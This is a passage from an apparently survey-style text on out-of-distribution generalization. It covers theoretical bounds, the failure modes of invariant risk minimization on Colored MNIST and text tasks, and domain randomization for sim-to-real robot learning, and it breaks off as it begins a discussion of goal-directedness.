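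These interventions are much stronger than the differences between most naturally occurring environments. Lee and colleagues point to experiments that use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disturb several genes at once. Photographs from two countries may differ in how often cows stand on grass, but the landscape varies within both. According to Lee and colleagues' error bound, detecting a causal link of a given strength also takes roughly four times as much data with twenty factors as with ten.

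### Counts for low error in new domains

Learning theorists have also asked how many environments, which they call domains, a learner needs to achieve low error in new domains. A learner can do this without identifying any feature.

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many domains a learner must sample at random from a family to find a rule that does reasonably well on every domain in the family, including those it has not seen. The answer depends on a new quantity, the domain shattering dimension, which they relate closely to the VC dimension. The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of rules is, given by the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Any class of rules that is learnable from a single distribution is therefore also learnable in this setting.

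The rule only has to be good enough in every domain, not necessarily the best possible in any. If every building in the family has lamps over nearly all of its docks and almost nowhere else, a robot that predicts reward from lamps meets this standard. Its engineers would have a reliable predictor for those buildings but would not know whether docks or lamps cause the reward. The guarantee also does not cover a warehouse outside the family that has lamps over its exits.

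Zheng (2026), in *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, derives how much data each domain must supply. The requirement has two parts. One is inversely proportional to the number of domains, and the other is a fixed minimum that depends on the VC dimension. Adding domains therefore reduces the number of samples needed from each, but not below that minimum. The simplified formula leaves out a positive term, so a dataset that just meets it may still be too small for the bound to apply at the desired accuracy.

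Zheng's bound for new domains concerns the average error across them, relative to the best classifier for each. It includes a term for how much the new domains differ from the training domains, rather than assuming that both come from the same source. The learner can neither reduce nor measure this term without data from the new domains, and it can easily dominate the bound. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound is uninformative once the two distances in the term add up to more than about 0.35 on average, although each can be as large as 0.83. A similar term appears in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (Zheng, 2026), which studies how penalizing complex rules helps when samples are small. In both papers, adding training domains or samples tightens the other terms but does not by itself bring the new domains closer to the training domains.

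## Where invariant risk minimization fails

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can rely on spurious features when there are too few training environments, and the remedy is to collect more environments. But IRM can also fail with many environments. The practical version tests for a weaker condition than invariance, and even the exact version has trouble when environments do not overlap, samples are finite, or the invariant features carry little information.

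### A predictor that passes the linear test

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the Colored MNIST task to two bits. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit and differs from Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment. X₂ stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which varies. Written as (α, β), the training environments are (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), and the test environment is (0.1, 0.9), where the colour usually differs from the label.

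The table shows what three methods learn from unlimited data. The loss is half the mean squared error, so a predictor that always outputs zero has a loss of 0.5.

| Method | Prediction if X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | Training losses | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with any classifier | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
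| IRM with a linear classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The losses are those that Kamath and colleagues report. The predictions in the first row actually give a test loss of about 0.30, which does not change the ranking.)

The sign of each prediction always matches the digit, so all three methods would classify every case alike. They differ in how much the colour changes the strength of the prediction. The linear version of IRM, which IRMv1 approximates, relies on the colour even more than ERM does and has the highest test loss.

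The linear version goes wrong because it checks only one thing in each environment, namely whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would reduce the error. For a predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, with a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, no such number exists if

w₁² + w₂² + 2abw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bw₂.

Each side is a straight line in b. If the two lines meet at two different values of b, they are the same line, so a predictor that passes in two environments passes in all of them. The lines coincide when w₁² + w₂² = aw₁ and 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. The second equation holds if w₂ = 0, and the first then gives the zero predictor and the invariant predictor 0.8X₁. The second equation also holds if w₁ = 1/(2a) = 0.625, and the first then gives w₂ = ±0.33. The positive value produces the last row of the table. Kamath and colleagues credit this derivation to Léon Bottou, one of IRM's inventors.

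Even infinitely many environments with α = 0.1 would therefore not rule out the wrong predictor. Its predictions are slightly too strong when digit and colour agree, and too weak when they disagree. In the first training environment, for example, the average label is 0.95 in the first column (agreement) and 0.38 in the second (disagreement), while the predictions are 0.96 and 0.29. The two errors cancel, so rescaling all the predictions does not help. They cancel even in the test environment, where the average labels are 0 and 0.98. An unrestricted classifier can correct the two cases separately, and the corrections differ between environments, so exact IRM rejects this predictor.

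The linear version chooses the predictor with the lowest training loss among those that pass. Additional environments help only if they bring the average β to between 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing the penalty weight λ does not help here, because the solution of IRMv1 then moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the wrong one, relying more and more on the colour.

The extra solutions exist only if α is below about 0.146 or above 0.854, since w₂² would otherwise be negative. In the original Colored MNIST task, α is 0.25, and the linear version finds the right predictor. Less label noise can thus make the method worse. With the logistic loss, the same problem appears when α is below about 0.077.

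Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with the two-bit example's values of α and β. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although the theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse. For both methods, the network with the best value of the training objective had about the same test loss as the zero predictor.

### Environments that do not overlap

IRM compares the average label between environments only at feature values that occur in both. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a network can avoid this comparison by producing different features in each environment. In the extreme case, the representation records only which environment an image came from, so no feature value occurs in both environments and no comparison is made.

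Guo and colleagues built a variant of Colored MNIST in which this shortcut is more accurate than using the digit. As in the original, the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. But 90% of the images in one training environment have label 1, compared with 10% in the other, so the environment alone predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

The network can usually infer the environment from an image's colour, although it does not receive the environment as an input. Images with label 1 are green with probability ρ in the first environment and blue with probability ρ in the second. Images with label 0 are red with probability ρ in both. At ρ = 0.9, about 82% of the first environment's images are green, and about 82% of the second's are red. In the test environment, most red images have label 1 instead of label 0.

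IRM's test accuracy fell sharply when ρ rose above 0.75. Balancing the two labels within each environment did not solve the problem. According to Guo and colleagues, the original task does not expose this failure because its two training environments are so similar that a network is unlikely to learn to tell them apart.

The environments have to differ enough to show that the colour is unreliable, but large differences make it easier for a network to tell them apart. Nonlinear versions of invariant causal prediction (ICP) similarly need the environments to overlap.

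Guo and colleagues propose adding a second penalty to IRM that matches the distribution of features across environments separately for each label. On their dataset, this performed considerably better than IRM alone. But like similar matching methods, it can fail when the mix of inputs changes between environments.

### Invariance in finite samples

A feature that is exactly invariant in the population is almost never exactly invariant in a sample. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments, in which α is 0.25 and β is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Given these exact values, IRM correctly returns 0.5X₁, a weight of 0.5 on the digit. To imitate sampling error, they change α to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251, and make similar small changes to β. The best weight on the digit alone is then 0.51 in the first environment, 0.49 in the second and 0.498 in the third. No single weight is optimal in all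 three, so the linear version of IRM returns the zero predictor.

IRMv1 is less strict because it penalizes violations instead of forbidding them. For small λ, it gives nearly the same results with the altered values as with the exact ones, but beyond some value of λ it suddenly switches to the zero predictor. The user therefore needs a λ large enough to suppress the spurious feature but small enough that sampling error doesn't trigger this switch, and Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it.

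ICP handles this better because its tests allow for differences due to chance. Kamath and colleagues suggest a similar tolerance for exact IRM, which would accept a classifier if its loss in each environment is within a small margin of the best classifier's loss there. They leave open how to implement this.

### Weak or missing invariant features

Exact IRM can also select the worse of two invariant features. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3X₁ given X₁ and 0.3X₂ given X₂, but no invariant predictor can use both. X₁ is non-zero two thirds of the time in every environment, but the frequency of non-zero X₂ varies. If X₂ is non-zero more often than X₁ in the training environments, IRM selects X₂. In a new environment where X₂ is nearly always zero, the predictor based on X₂ is no better than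 one that ignores the input, even though the relation between X₂ and the label has not changed.

A relation that holds in infinitely many training environments can still change elsewhere. Suppose that in training β takes every value between 0 and 0.3 while α stays at 0.1. The digit's relation to the label is then invariant, but it changes if later environments keep β at 0.3 and vary α. Kamath and colleagues prove that exact IRM avoids this problem if the probabilities in each environment are analytic functions of some underlying parameters. Roughly, the behaviour of an analytic function over any small range fixes its behaviour everywhere. Under this condition, almost any two training environments are enough if the input and the label have finitely many possible values. But a researcher cannot verify from the training environments alone that the probabilities are analytic.

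A useful invariant predictor may also not exist. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Moment Alignment*, consider this the normal case in practice, unless someone has trained or processed the features to make them invariant. They derive an error bound for such cases, which improves as the derivatives of the loss become more similar across environments, but it assumes that the new environment is a mixture of the training environments. The bound does not apply to Colored MNIST, because mixing environments where the colour is wrong 10% and 20% of the time cannot produce one where it is wrong 90% of the time.

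### Benchmarks and the choice of settings

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021), by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, introduced DomainBed, a test suite for comparing such methods fairly. It contains seven image datasets, each divided into several environments. DomainBed trains each method on all but one environment of a dataset and tests it on the one left out. Every method gets the same number of tries with randomly drawn hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as λ.

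DomainBed reports results under three rules for choosing which try counts. The first picks the try that does best on held-out examples from the training environments. The second picks the one that does best on a training environment held out entirely. The third picks the one that does best on the test environment, which a real user could not do. Kamath and colleagues summarize the results as showing that ERM with current networks and data augmentation performed as well as the best methods available. Guo and colleagues suggest that IRM did worse than ERM because the networks' high-dimensional features seldom overlap between environments.

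The choice of hyperparameters also affects how to read the original Colored MNIST result. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues selected the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments, so its test accuracy depended partly on test data. When Kamath and colleagues drew the hyperparameters at random, IRMv1 still clearly outperformed ERM. But when they picked the network that scored best on the training objective, its test loss was notably worse than the zero predictor's, even though a good IRM network was among the candidates.

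Newer comparisons give mixed results. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) uses IRM as a baseline for its own method. Its datasets include Waterbirds, which places birds on land or water backgrounds, and Spawrious, which contains generated pictures of dog breeds on backgrounds that change at test time. The worst group is the combination of label and spurious feature with the lowest accuracy.

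| Dataset | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, worst group | IRM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 33.0% | 65.1% | 25.1% | 64.6% |
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 89.2% | 23.7% | 84.4% |
| Spawrious, easy | 91.0% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 86.2% |
| Spawrious, hard | 77.4% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 35.2% |

Medina and colleagues tried 20 random settings and judged the models by the mean of average and worst-group accuracy. Computing worst-group accuracy requires labels for the spurious feature, which removes much of the reason for using IRM. IRM was also trained on equal numbers of examples from each environment, while ERM was trained on examples drawn at random. Four other methods that sampled equally from each environment reached between 84.7% and 85.6% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, almost the same as IRM, so sampling may explain much of IRM's lead over ERM on that dataset.

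### Three proposed remedies

An information bottleneck limits how much information the representation carries. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) add one to IRM in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They show that invariance alone can fail in classification when the invariant features completely determine the label, and that IRM with the bottleneck can succeed in that case if the shifts between environments meet further conditions. In the two-bit example, the limit might help because it favours the invariant predictor, which has two possible outputs, over the wrong one, which has four. If the limit is too tight, though, it favours the zero predictor, which has only one.

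*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2021) addresses the lack of environment labels. The method starts from an ordinary trained model and looks for the two-way split of the data on which the model's predictions most violate invariance. An invariant method can then treat the two parts as environments. This is promising if the ordinary model relies mainly on the spurious feature, but if it relies mainly on the right one, the split may make that feature look unstable.

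Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that when environments are not given, learning invariant features is impossible without further assumptions or information. In the two-bit example, pooling equal amounts of data from (0.1, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.25), where the digit is invariant, gives a dataset in which the digit is wrong 10% of the time and the colour 22.5% of the time. Pooling equal amounts from (0.05, 0.225) and (0.15, 0.225), where the colour is invariant, gives exactly the same distribution. No algorithm given only the pooled data can distinguish the two cases. Lin and colleagues use additional variables, such as the time or place of each observation, to guide the split into environments, and give conditions under which this works.

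The third remedy is to retrain only the last layer of an ordinary network. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that a network trained with ERM often represents the useful features but gives them too little weight in its last layer. They retrain that layer on a small dataset in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label. This avoids IRM's difficult optimization problem. However, someone has to know what the spurious feature is to balance the data, and the method cannot restore a useful feature that the earlier layers have discarded.

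### Text classifiers and language models

IRM's results on language tasks depend heavily on where the environments come from. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which IRM had no consistent advantage over ERM on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts that includes text. In a study on judging whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were natural genres of text. It did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

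Grunenwald and colleagues also built their environments around spurious features they knew beforehand. They used three collections of texts and three ways of creating a spurious relation: making the feature depend on the label, giving both a hidden common cause, and selecting examples in which the two agree. In one experiment with book reviews, they inserted words that agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data. On the test data, ERM had an accuracy of 11.7% and IRM 67.2%. Across all nine combinations, IRM's accuracy was 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points higher than ERM's on the test data, but 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data that resembled the training data.

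The group also tested IRM on a spurious relation that occurs in real text, between gender and profession in online biographies. For each pair of professions, they created two artificial environments by resampling the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype in 99% of cases in one and 80% in the other. At test time, they reversed the relation. Average accuracy over ten pairs was 43.4% for ERM and 78.8% for IRM. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, ERM scored 8.4% and IRM scored 47.1%, still below the 50% expected by chance.

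In a third experiment, film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman mostly when they were positive and Adam Sandler mostly when they were negative. With a λ of 100, the choice of actor affected IRM's accuracy far less than ERM's. When a positive review mentioned Sandler or a negative one mentioned Freeman, accuracy was 67.1% for IRM and 57.4% for ERM. On unaltered reviews, however, IRM's accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 75.9% for ERM. With a λ of 10, IRM had slightly better overall test accuracy than ERM but kept most of the reliance on the actors.

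In all these experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues trained only a linear layer on top of DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights they kept fixed. They note that IRM may behave differently when all the weights are trained, since a larger network has more ways to satisfy the penalty without learning the intended features.

In *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) compared IRM with other methods for training LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on reasoning problems. They had a larger model, GPT-4.5, rewrite problems as questions about mathematics, medicine, law and science while keeping the logical structure the same. The four subjects served as environments. Here too the researchers decided in advance that the subject matter was spurious, although they did not have to list the words that express it.

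On four benchmarks, IRM's accuracy outside the training distribution was about three points higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning. These results call for caution because the text of the paper gives the gain as about four points, and several figures in its other experiments are suspiciously uniform. One of those experiments averaged the updates from the four subjects without an invariance penalty. It reached 75.1% on the first benchmark, compared with 69.1% for IRM, which suggests that the varied problems may have helped more than the penalty did.

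## Domain randomization in robot learning

Domain randomization, which roboticists have used for years, relies on varied training data rather than an invariance penalty. Learning by trial and error on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so researchers often train robots in a simulator. Because no simulator matches the real world exactly, they train in many versions of the simulator and hope that the real world will resemble one more version.

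The versions differ in a list of parameters, written ξ, such as friction, the mass of each part or the colour of the table. The researcher chooses a probability distribution p for ξ. Training then looks for the policy π, a rule that turns the robot's observations into actions, with the highest average return. *Physical AI* (2026) writes this as

maximize over π: E[J(π; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

J(π; ξ) is the expected total reward of policy π in a simulator with parameters ξ. In practice, researchers usually draw a new ξ at the start of each episode (one attempt at the task).

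*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes two types of domain randomization. Visual randomization varies what the robot sees, such as lighting, textures and backgrounds. Dynamics randomization varies how things move, by changing masses, joint friction or contact forces. Visual randomization resembles data augmentation, but *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) points out that augmentation can only alter an image after the simulator has produced it, whereas randomization can change the scene itself.

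### Ordinary training on a designed mixture

Averaging the return within each version of the simulator and then across versions gives the same number as averaging over all episodes, so domain randomization is ordinary training (ERM) on a mixture the researcher designed. This is exact for an image classifier but only an analogy for a robot, because the robot's actions affect the data it collects. The objective has no term that compares environments, and the training algorithm does not need the value of ξ that produced each episode.

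Domain randomization works by changing the data. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) divides a scene into relevant properties x, such as an object's position, and irrelevant properties e, such as its texture, and samples them independently. If the label does not depend on e, minimizing the average loss pushes the network towards predictions that ignore e.

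Tossing a coin at each spot in the robot's training rooms to decide whether to hang a lamp there would have this effect. This method requires no penalty and no minimum number of environments.

Randomization does not affect features that the engineers leave alone. If every dock still hums, the robot may rely on the hum. A feature that never varies cannot help the robot choose between actions during training, but the policy may depend on its usual value and fail when that value changes.

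The engineers therefore have to suspect that the lamps are an unreliable cue before they can randomize them. If lamps hang over 80% of docks in one set of rooms and 90% in another, IRM can in principle detect the problem without that suspicion, using only a label for each set.

### Averaging and adapting

Suppose a robot chooses a number a at each step and incurs a loss of (a − ξ)², where ξ is 1 in half of the episodes and 3 in the other half. After each step, the robot observes its error, a − ξ.

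A policy without memory has to choose the same way at every step. Its average cost is

½(a − 1)² + ½(a − 3)² = (a − 2)² + 1,

so it picks 2 and pays 1 every step. This action is the best one in neither environment, so it would fail IRM's test.

A policy with memory can also start with 2. If the error is +1, then ξ is 1, and if it is −1, then ξ is 3. The policy chooses the right number from the second step on and pays nothing more. Its actions differ between environments, but its cost after the first step is always zero. What stays constant here is success at the task, which the policy achieves by adapting and not by a fixed response. (If the robot observed only its cost, starting with 2 would reveal nothing, because the cost is 1 in both cases. The robot would do better to start slightly to one side, at 2.1 for example, and accept an average first cost of 1.01 in return for finding out ξ.)

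The table shows what happens if ξ is 5 in the real world, outside the training range.

| Policy | Cost if ξ = 1 or 3 | Cost if ξ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose 2 | 1 every step | 9 every step |
| Choose 2, then subtract the error from the last action | 1, then 0 | 9, then 0 |
| Choose 2, then choose 1 if the error was positive and 3 if it was negative | 1, then 0 | 9, then 4 every step |

The two policies with memory behave identically in training, so training cannot determine which one the researcher gets. Memory lets a policy adapt to new conditions but does not guarantee that it will. Drawing ξ from many values between 1 and 3 would rule out the last policy, but not every policy that fails when ξ is 5.

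Memory also affects which features randomization makes useless. Suppose the engineers toss one coin for each building. If it lands heads, they hang the lamps over the docks, and if tails, everywhere else. Across all buildings, lamps and docks are unrelated, so a robot without memory cannot use the lamps. A robot with memory can visit one lamp, learn which kind of building it is in, and use the lamps from then on. To prevent this, the engineers have to toss a separate coin for each spot.

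How often researchers redraw the parameters also matters in practice. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Redrawing the camera position in every frame instead of once per episode raised success on the real robot by roughly 3–8%, and redrawing the background raised it by up to about 13%. These gains may simply come from more varied images.

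### Three experiments with real robots

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained networks to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. Their simulated images were crude, with a random colour, gradient or checker pattern on every surface. They also varied the lights, the camera and up to ten distracting objects. On 480 real photographs, the networks located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using two of the networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

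The experiment's results also depended on what the researchers varied. They randomized colour, so a network could recognize its object only by shape and size, and it could still find the object next to others of the same colour. Accuracy fell considerably when they used fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures. When they left distracting objects out of training, the average error on real images with such objects rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. They kept the table height fixed because it is hard to determine distance with a single uncalibrated camera. The networks could therefore rely on that height, and would probably misjudge positions on a taller table. In the 2026 study of robot arms, varying the table height and camera position improved success more than varying backgrounds, lighting or distracting objects.

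Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to the simulator's physics in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. A robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The group randomized 95 parameters, many over wide ranges. The mass of each part of the arm, for example, varied from a quarter to four times its default value. They compared networks that saw only the current situation with one that had memory and could infer the physics from what had happened so far.

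| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, randomized training | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| No memory, randomized training | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| No memory, no randomization | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly helped. The advantage of memory on the real robot is less certain, because a 22-point difference could be due to chance with so few trials. Another network had no memory of its own but received the last eight observations and actions as input, and it succeeded in 70% of 20 real trials.

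Peng and colleagues also retrained the policy with one parameter at a time held fixed. Success on the real robot fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. An engineer might well have expected mass to matter more than delay. The policy trained with all the parameters randomized still succeeded 91% of the time after the researchers stuck a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck.

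Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, taught a five-fingered robot hand at OpenAI to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. Existing software worked out the sequence of moves, so the network only had to carry them out. The researchers no longer set the ranges by hand. Their method, automatic domain randomization, works as follows:

1. Start with every physical parameter fixed at a calibrated value.
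2. Pick one parameter at random, set it to the upper or lower end of its current range, draw the others at random, and measure how well the policy performs.
3. After enough such tests, widen the range at that end if average performance is above a high threshold, and narrow it if performance is below a low threshold.

These steps repeat throughout training, so the task gets harder as the policy improves. The group tested the method on the cube and on the easier task of turning a block to a series of target positions. The block columns in the table show the average number of targets reached in a row, capped at 50. Each result on the real hand comes from ten trials.

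| Training | Block, simulation | Block, real hand | Cube, half of a full scramble | Cube, full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, 2 weeks | 42.5 | 2.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, 2 weeks | 40.5 | 13.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 60% | 20% |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but on the real hand the one with automatic ranges reached about five times as many targets. The last policy had even wider ranges, but it also trained for longer and with more computing power, so the ranges may not explain all of its lead. The cube results in the table depended on sensors inside the cube that measured the angles of its faces. With cameras alone, the hand completed half a scramble in 20% of trials and never completed a full one.

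Akkaya and colleagues had expected wide randomization ranges to help because a network of limited size cannot memorize a separate solution for each of a vast number of environments, so it has to learn to adapt. They looked for evidence of this in 10,000 simulated trials. The policy's first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. When they erased the policy's memory partway through a trial, flips slowed sharply and then sped up again. They also trained a second network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was no better than chance at the start of a trial but soon rose above 80%. For the cube's mass, which probably matters less for turning faces, accuracy was only 50–60%.

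### Bounds on the gap between simulation and reality

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse how much return a policy trained with domain randomization can lose in the real world. They treat the simulator as a set of M equally likely worlds and assume that one of them is the real world. Training finds the policy with the highest average return over all M worlds, and this policy may use everything it has observed so far. The sim-to-real gap is the return of the best policy for the real world minus the return of the trained policy there.

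Chen and colleagues also assume that the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. Without this, one early mistake could be permanent. For a task of H steps, they prove that:

- The gap is at most of order D√(M³H), apart from a logarithmic factor.
- It grows only as a power of log H if, for any two of the worlds, some action in some state has noticeably different results.
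- No policy can do better than order √(DMH) on every such set of worlds.

By the first bound, a task 100 times as long has a gap about ten times as large, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to H, as it does for the policy that always picks 2.

One step of the proof shows why maximizing the average return also limits the loss in the real world. Suppose some policy loses at most C in every world. The randomized policy has the highest average return, so its average loss is also at most C. The real world has weight 1/M in that average, and no loss is negative, so the loss in the real world is at most M × C. In the example with ξ equal to 1 or 3, the adaptive policy loses 1 in both cases, so the bound is 2. Chen and colleagues then only need to construct a policy with a small C, such as one that first tries the most informative actions and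 then acts optimally for the world it has identified.

When parameters vary continuously, the factor M becomes 1 divided by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one, so the bound is weak if the researcher rarely samples such worlds. Suppose that ξ is 3 in only 10% of training episodes and 1 in the rest. A policy without memory then picks 1.2 and incurs a loss of 3.24 at every step when ξ is 3, even though its training range included that value.

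With many parameters, the probability of sampling a simulated world close to reality can become extremely small. If a world were close to reality only when each of Peng and colleagues' 95 parameters fell in the right tenth of its values, the probability would be 10⁻⁹⁵, and the bound would be useless. Their robot worked anyway, perhaps because most of the parameters made little difference or because the policy generalized better than the bound guarantees.

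The bounds also apply only when the number of possible actions is finite. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization of a Cart-Pole System* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of have this restriction, while most robots choose forces or angles from a continuous range.

### Ranges that are too wide, too narrow or beside the point

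Wider ranges are more likely to include real-world conditions, but they can make a policy overcautious. A robot that must walk on both ice and carpet without knowing which it is on may take small steps on both. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with intermediate ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly changed.

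Randomizing physics over even a small range can help. In *GzDRL* (2026), simulated drones learned to balance a pole while their mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10%. The randomized policy received less reward than an ordinary one during training (398 against 428), but more in 1,000 test episodes with varied physics (643 against 440). It also faced a harder task during training, so its lower reward there does not prove that it was overcautious.

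Policies can also fail because the randomization ranges don't match real conditions. When Akkaya and colleagues reran a policy from their earlier work on the block task, it reached 4.0 targets in a row, down from 18.8 originally, presumably because they had since changed the hand and the simulator. Their new policy with manually set ranges reached 42.5 in simulation but 2.7 on the real hand, which they attribute to not having retuned the ranges for the new hardware. Good results in simulation therefore don't show that the ranges are right. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), policies trained with and without randomization performed about equally well in simulation.

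The simulator may also lack an effect altogether, which is a harder problem because no value of ξ can then reproduce it. Tobin and colleagues give parts that bend, play between gears, and wear as examples. In the first simulator for the robot hand, the two outer joints of each finger always turned by about the same amount, whereas on the real hand, as on a human one, the inner joint bends first. Akkaya and colleagues had to add a simulated tendon and pulleys to reproduce this, and performance improved significantly. They also added models of delay and gear play, and used random neural networks to disturb the simulation in ways that might stand in for effects they had missed.

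A policy can have a high average return and still fail in rare environments, including the few that would distinguish between two candidate goals. *Physical AI* recommends reporting results for groups of conditions as well as the overall average.

### Choosing ranges with data

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends first estimating the simulator's parameters from measurements of the real robot, known as system identification, and then randomizing only what remains uncertain, within plausible ranges around the estimates. The ranges should also reflect dependencies between parameters, because impossible combinations may teach the policy the wrong invariances. But careful choices differ between robots. The bicycle project used fewer parameters than a comparable project, with wider ranges. In the bicycle project, randomizing how strongly the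 motors respond had no clear benefit, although Peng and colleagues had included a similar parameter.

Other methods adjust the ranges during training. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) contrasts static randomization, which usually draws from a fixed distribution, with adaptive methods, the most advanced of which use real-world data to guide the simulation. The automatic method of Akkaya and colleagues is also adaptive, but after the initial calibration it widens a range whenever the policy performs well enough, whether or not the real world varies in that respect. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s². The method's main advantage may be the gradual increase in difficulty, since new policies that the group trained from scratch on fixed ranges took longer to learn when the ranges were wider.

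*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to AI agents that use software tools. Garbled text replaces sensor noise, and temporary tool errors replace unreliable motors. As in robotics, the designer has to list in advance what might go wrong.

For one simple class of systems, theory now shows how wide the ranges should be. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, study systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, with costs that grow as the square of both. The researcher runs N experiments on the real system, estimates its parameters, and then chooses a controller in one of three ways:

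- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control minimizes the worst case over all parameter values that are consistent with the data.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over those same values.

One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. Suppose the state grows by 5% per step without control, but the researcher estimates 1%. If the cost function penalizes control heavily, the best controller for the estimate removes only 4.24% of the state per step, so the real state still grows by 0.76% per step, without limit. Randomizing over a range that extends past 5% would prevent this, because a controller that fails to stabilize even a small share of the sampled systems has an infinite average cost.

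Wide ranges also worsen the error bound of Fujinami and colleagues, which includes a term proportional to the variance of the sampled parameters. If the researcher samples only values consistent with the data, the range narrows as the data accumulate, and the excess cost falls in proportion to 1/N. Apart from a constant factor, this matches the best rate any method can achieve. Certainty equivalence also matches it. The bound for robust control falls as 1/N too, but it can be larger. In simulations, randomization and robust control both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence, and randomization then improved faster than robust control. Fujinami and colleagues could not prove that randomization has an advantage over certainty equivalence when data are scarce.

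*Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) adds an algorithm for finding the randomized controller. The algorithm lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every step and keeps them stable, but finite-sample guarantees for learning from data and extensions to nonlinear systems remain future work. Fujinami and colleagues also assume that the real system is linear and probably lies within the sampled range. They leave open how well randomization works when the simulator has the wrong form, although they consider its ability to handle such errors a key reason for its success on real robots.

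## Persistence and plasticity as marks of goal-directedness

In the example with the unknown ξ, the adaptive policy chose different numbers in different simulators but soon achieved the same result in all of them. Philosophers of biology have long treated such varied behaviour with a constant outcome as the mark of a goal. They wanted to explain how a woodpecker hunting for grubs or a heat-seeking missile can be directed at something, without supposing that future events cause present ones or that every such system has a mind.

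### Three definitions

Suppose a house loses 100 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the outside air. A thermostat adjusts the heater until a sensor on the wall is at 20°. The heater then supplies 1,000 watts when it is 10° outside and 3,000 watts when it is −10°.

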